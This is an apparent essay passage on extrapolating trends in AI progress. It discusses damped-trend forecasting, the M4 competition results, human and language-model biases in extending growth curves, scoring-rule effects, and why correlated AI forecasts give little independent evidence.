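Competitions avoid much of that selection problem, because the organisers collect thousands of series without looking for those on which a particular method fails. They tend to favour flattening. In 1985, the statisticians Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed a "damped" trend, in which each step adds a fixed fraction *φ* of what the previous step added:

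forecast after h steps = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × slope.

If *φ* is 1, the forecast is a straight line. With a *φ* of 0.9 a year, an ECI frontier starting at 160 and rising by 14 points a year would reach 172.6 after one year instead of 174, and about 203 after four years instead of 216. It would eventually level off at 286.

The M4 competition of 2018 tested forecasting methods on 100,000 series, mostly from business, economics, finance and demography. Forecasts with a damped trend had an average percentage error of about 12.7%, compared with 13.8% for those with a straight trend. A method that ignored the trend had an error of 13.1%, so for a typical series in the competition, it was more accurate than projecting the full trend.

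Damping can be interpreted as a penalty for the chance that a trend stops. If a trend has a 10% chance each year of stopping for good, its expected growth in each year is 0.9 times that of the year before, which is the damped line with a *φ* of 0.9. In general, the yearly chance of stopping is 1 − *φ*. But the damped line is an average of possible futures, most of which either follow the old trend or stop. A forecaster who reports only the average hides both possibilities.

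The competition results also don't transfer directly to AI. The typical series is a sales figure or an economic indicator, whose recent slope is often partly noise, and the monthly series were forecast only 18 months ahead. A damped line also can't speed up, so choosing *φ* can't account for the kind of break that AI forecasters have mostly missed.

### How people and language models extend a curve

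People damp trends even without a formula. In laboratory experiments, people who see a rising series usually forecast values below its trend line, and people who see a falling series forecast values above it. One explanation is that they start from the last value and don't adjust far enough. The psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers reported in 2013 that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because people's forecasts for shallow trends were too steep. People seemed to adjust their forecasts towards the slope they expected of a typical trend, which would be sensible if most real trends flatten.

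People make far larger errors with exponential growth. In a 1975 study by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, it was common for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them didn't help. For example, each number in the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 is about 2.7 times the last. Five steps later the series reaches about 22,000, but someone who keeps adding the last difference of 93 gets only 613.

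Language models can make the opposite mistake, as they did with the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series. In the same May 2026 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Merrill and colleagues also generated series that the models couldn't have seen in training by having AI players compete in FreeCiv, an open-source empire-building game. They froze each game, described its state to 28 models and asked for five percentiles of quantities such as an empire's treasury or territory at seven points in the future.

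Models with higher ECI scores made better forecasts at the shortest distance (a correlation of +0.67) but worse ones at the longest (−0.42). The reversal came from quantities that could collapse. Stronger models did worse on an empire's treasury, which fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games. They still did slightly better on the number of technologies an empire had, which can't fall.

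The simulations covered 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced transmission. The models received 60 steps of growth and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. The correlation was −0.62, compared with +0.61 for linear growth followed by the same kind of crash.

Both model size and later training contributed to the error. The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. On the simulated crashes, this training made the error at least ten times as large in 41% of the series for the 70-billion-parameter model and in 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model.

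The researchers gave the models 12 weeks of each of 1,339 measles series from American states, and had not picked these seasons by how they ended. Stronger models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Their upper percentiles were higher, which put them closer to the peaks in severe seasons but much too high in ordinary seasons, which were more common. This reversal did not occur for influenza, which grew less explosively.

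In the FreeCiv games, changing the score reversed the result for the quantities that could fall. The correlation with capability was −0.50 under the CRPS, but +0.50 when Merrill and colleagues converted the same percentiles into answers to yes-or-no questions and used the Brier score. Someone who tests AI forecasters only on whether a trend will pass some threshold could therefore pick the one with the worst upper tail.

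### Why these results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether growth continued after the forecast. In the experiments on exponential growth, the correct answer was always that it continued, so the design guaranteed that anyone who expected a slowdown would be wrong. Growth always broke in the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series, so the same cautious forecaster would do well there. Neither test can show how often growth breaks, which a break weight is supposed to reflect.

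The scale used to score forecasts also affects how bad an overshoot looks. Suppose an AI's true time horizon is 40 hours. Forecasts of 10 hours and 160 hours are both wrong by a factor of four, but the first is off by 30 hours and the second by 120. A score in hours, cases or prices therefore penalises overshooting an exponential much more than undershooting it by the same factor, while a score on a logarithmic scale penalises both equally. Part of the case against aggressive extrapolation comes from this choice of scale, but not all of it, since a median forecast millions of times too high scores very badly on any scale.

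How far ahead a forecast looks has a similar effect. Over a few weeks, a growing epidemic usually keeps growing, and the models that followed the growth most closely did best. Over several months, it usually peaks. AI forecasts for the next year may be like the two-week measles forecasts, in which case damping would make them less accurate, and forecasts for 2035 may be more like the 20-week ones. Nobody knows how far ahead the change happens for AI. The measles researchers could find it because they had 35 completed seasons to check.

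The results also come from different kinds of trend. Damping does better in forecasting competitions because many of the trends are temporary. The solar power trend had a more durable cause, falling costs, and flattened when a policy change lowered what producers earned. AI developers' growing spending on compute looks more like the solar case for now, but that is a judgement about causes, which can't be established by scoring past forecasts.

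### Why a few AI forecasts can't fix the penalty

Nearly all the recent misses on AI underestimated the pace of progress. Todd and Cotra expected slower progress than occurred, an S-curve fitted to time horizons predicted a plateau that didn't arrive, and the AI Futures Project later inferred a speed-up to which its model had given less than 4% probability. A natural reading is that these are four pieces of evidence for giving acceleration a much higher weight.

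But they overlap in time, and they all concern the same few companies and the same improvements in reasoning and programming. If *n* forecasts have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, their average error is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 forecasts are worth 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand are worth about two. The true correlation for AI forecasts is unknown, but 0.5 doesn't seem high for benchmarks that the same new models keep breaking. Had progress slowed in early 2026, most of these forecasters would have looked too bold together.

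Even independent evidence would accumulate slowly. Suppose the chance of a break each year is either 5% or 10%. A year with a break would favour the 10% figure by 2 to 1, but a year without one would favour the 5% figure by only 1.06 to 1 (0.95/0.90). It would take 55 independent years without a break to favour 5% by 20 to 1. Adding more AI benchmarks doesn't add independent evidence if their trends all tend to break at once.

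Forecasters' track records don't solve this problem either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on any of the long-term risks examined, including those from AI.
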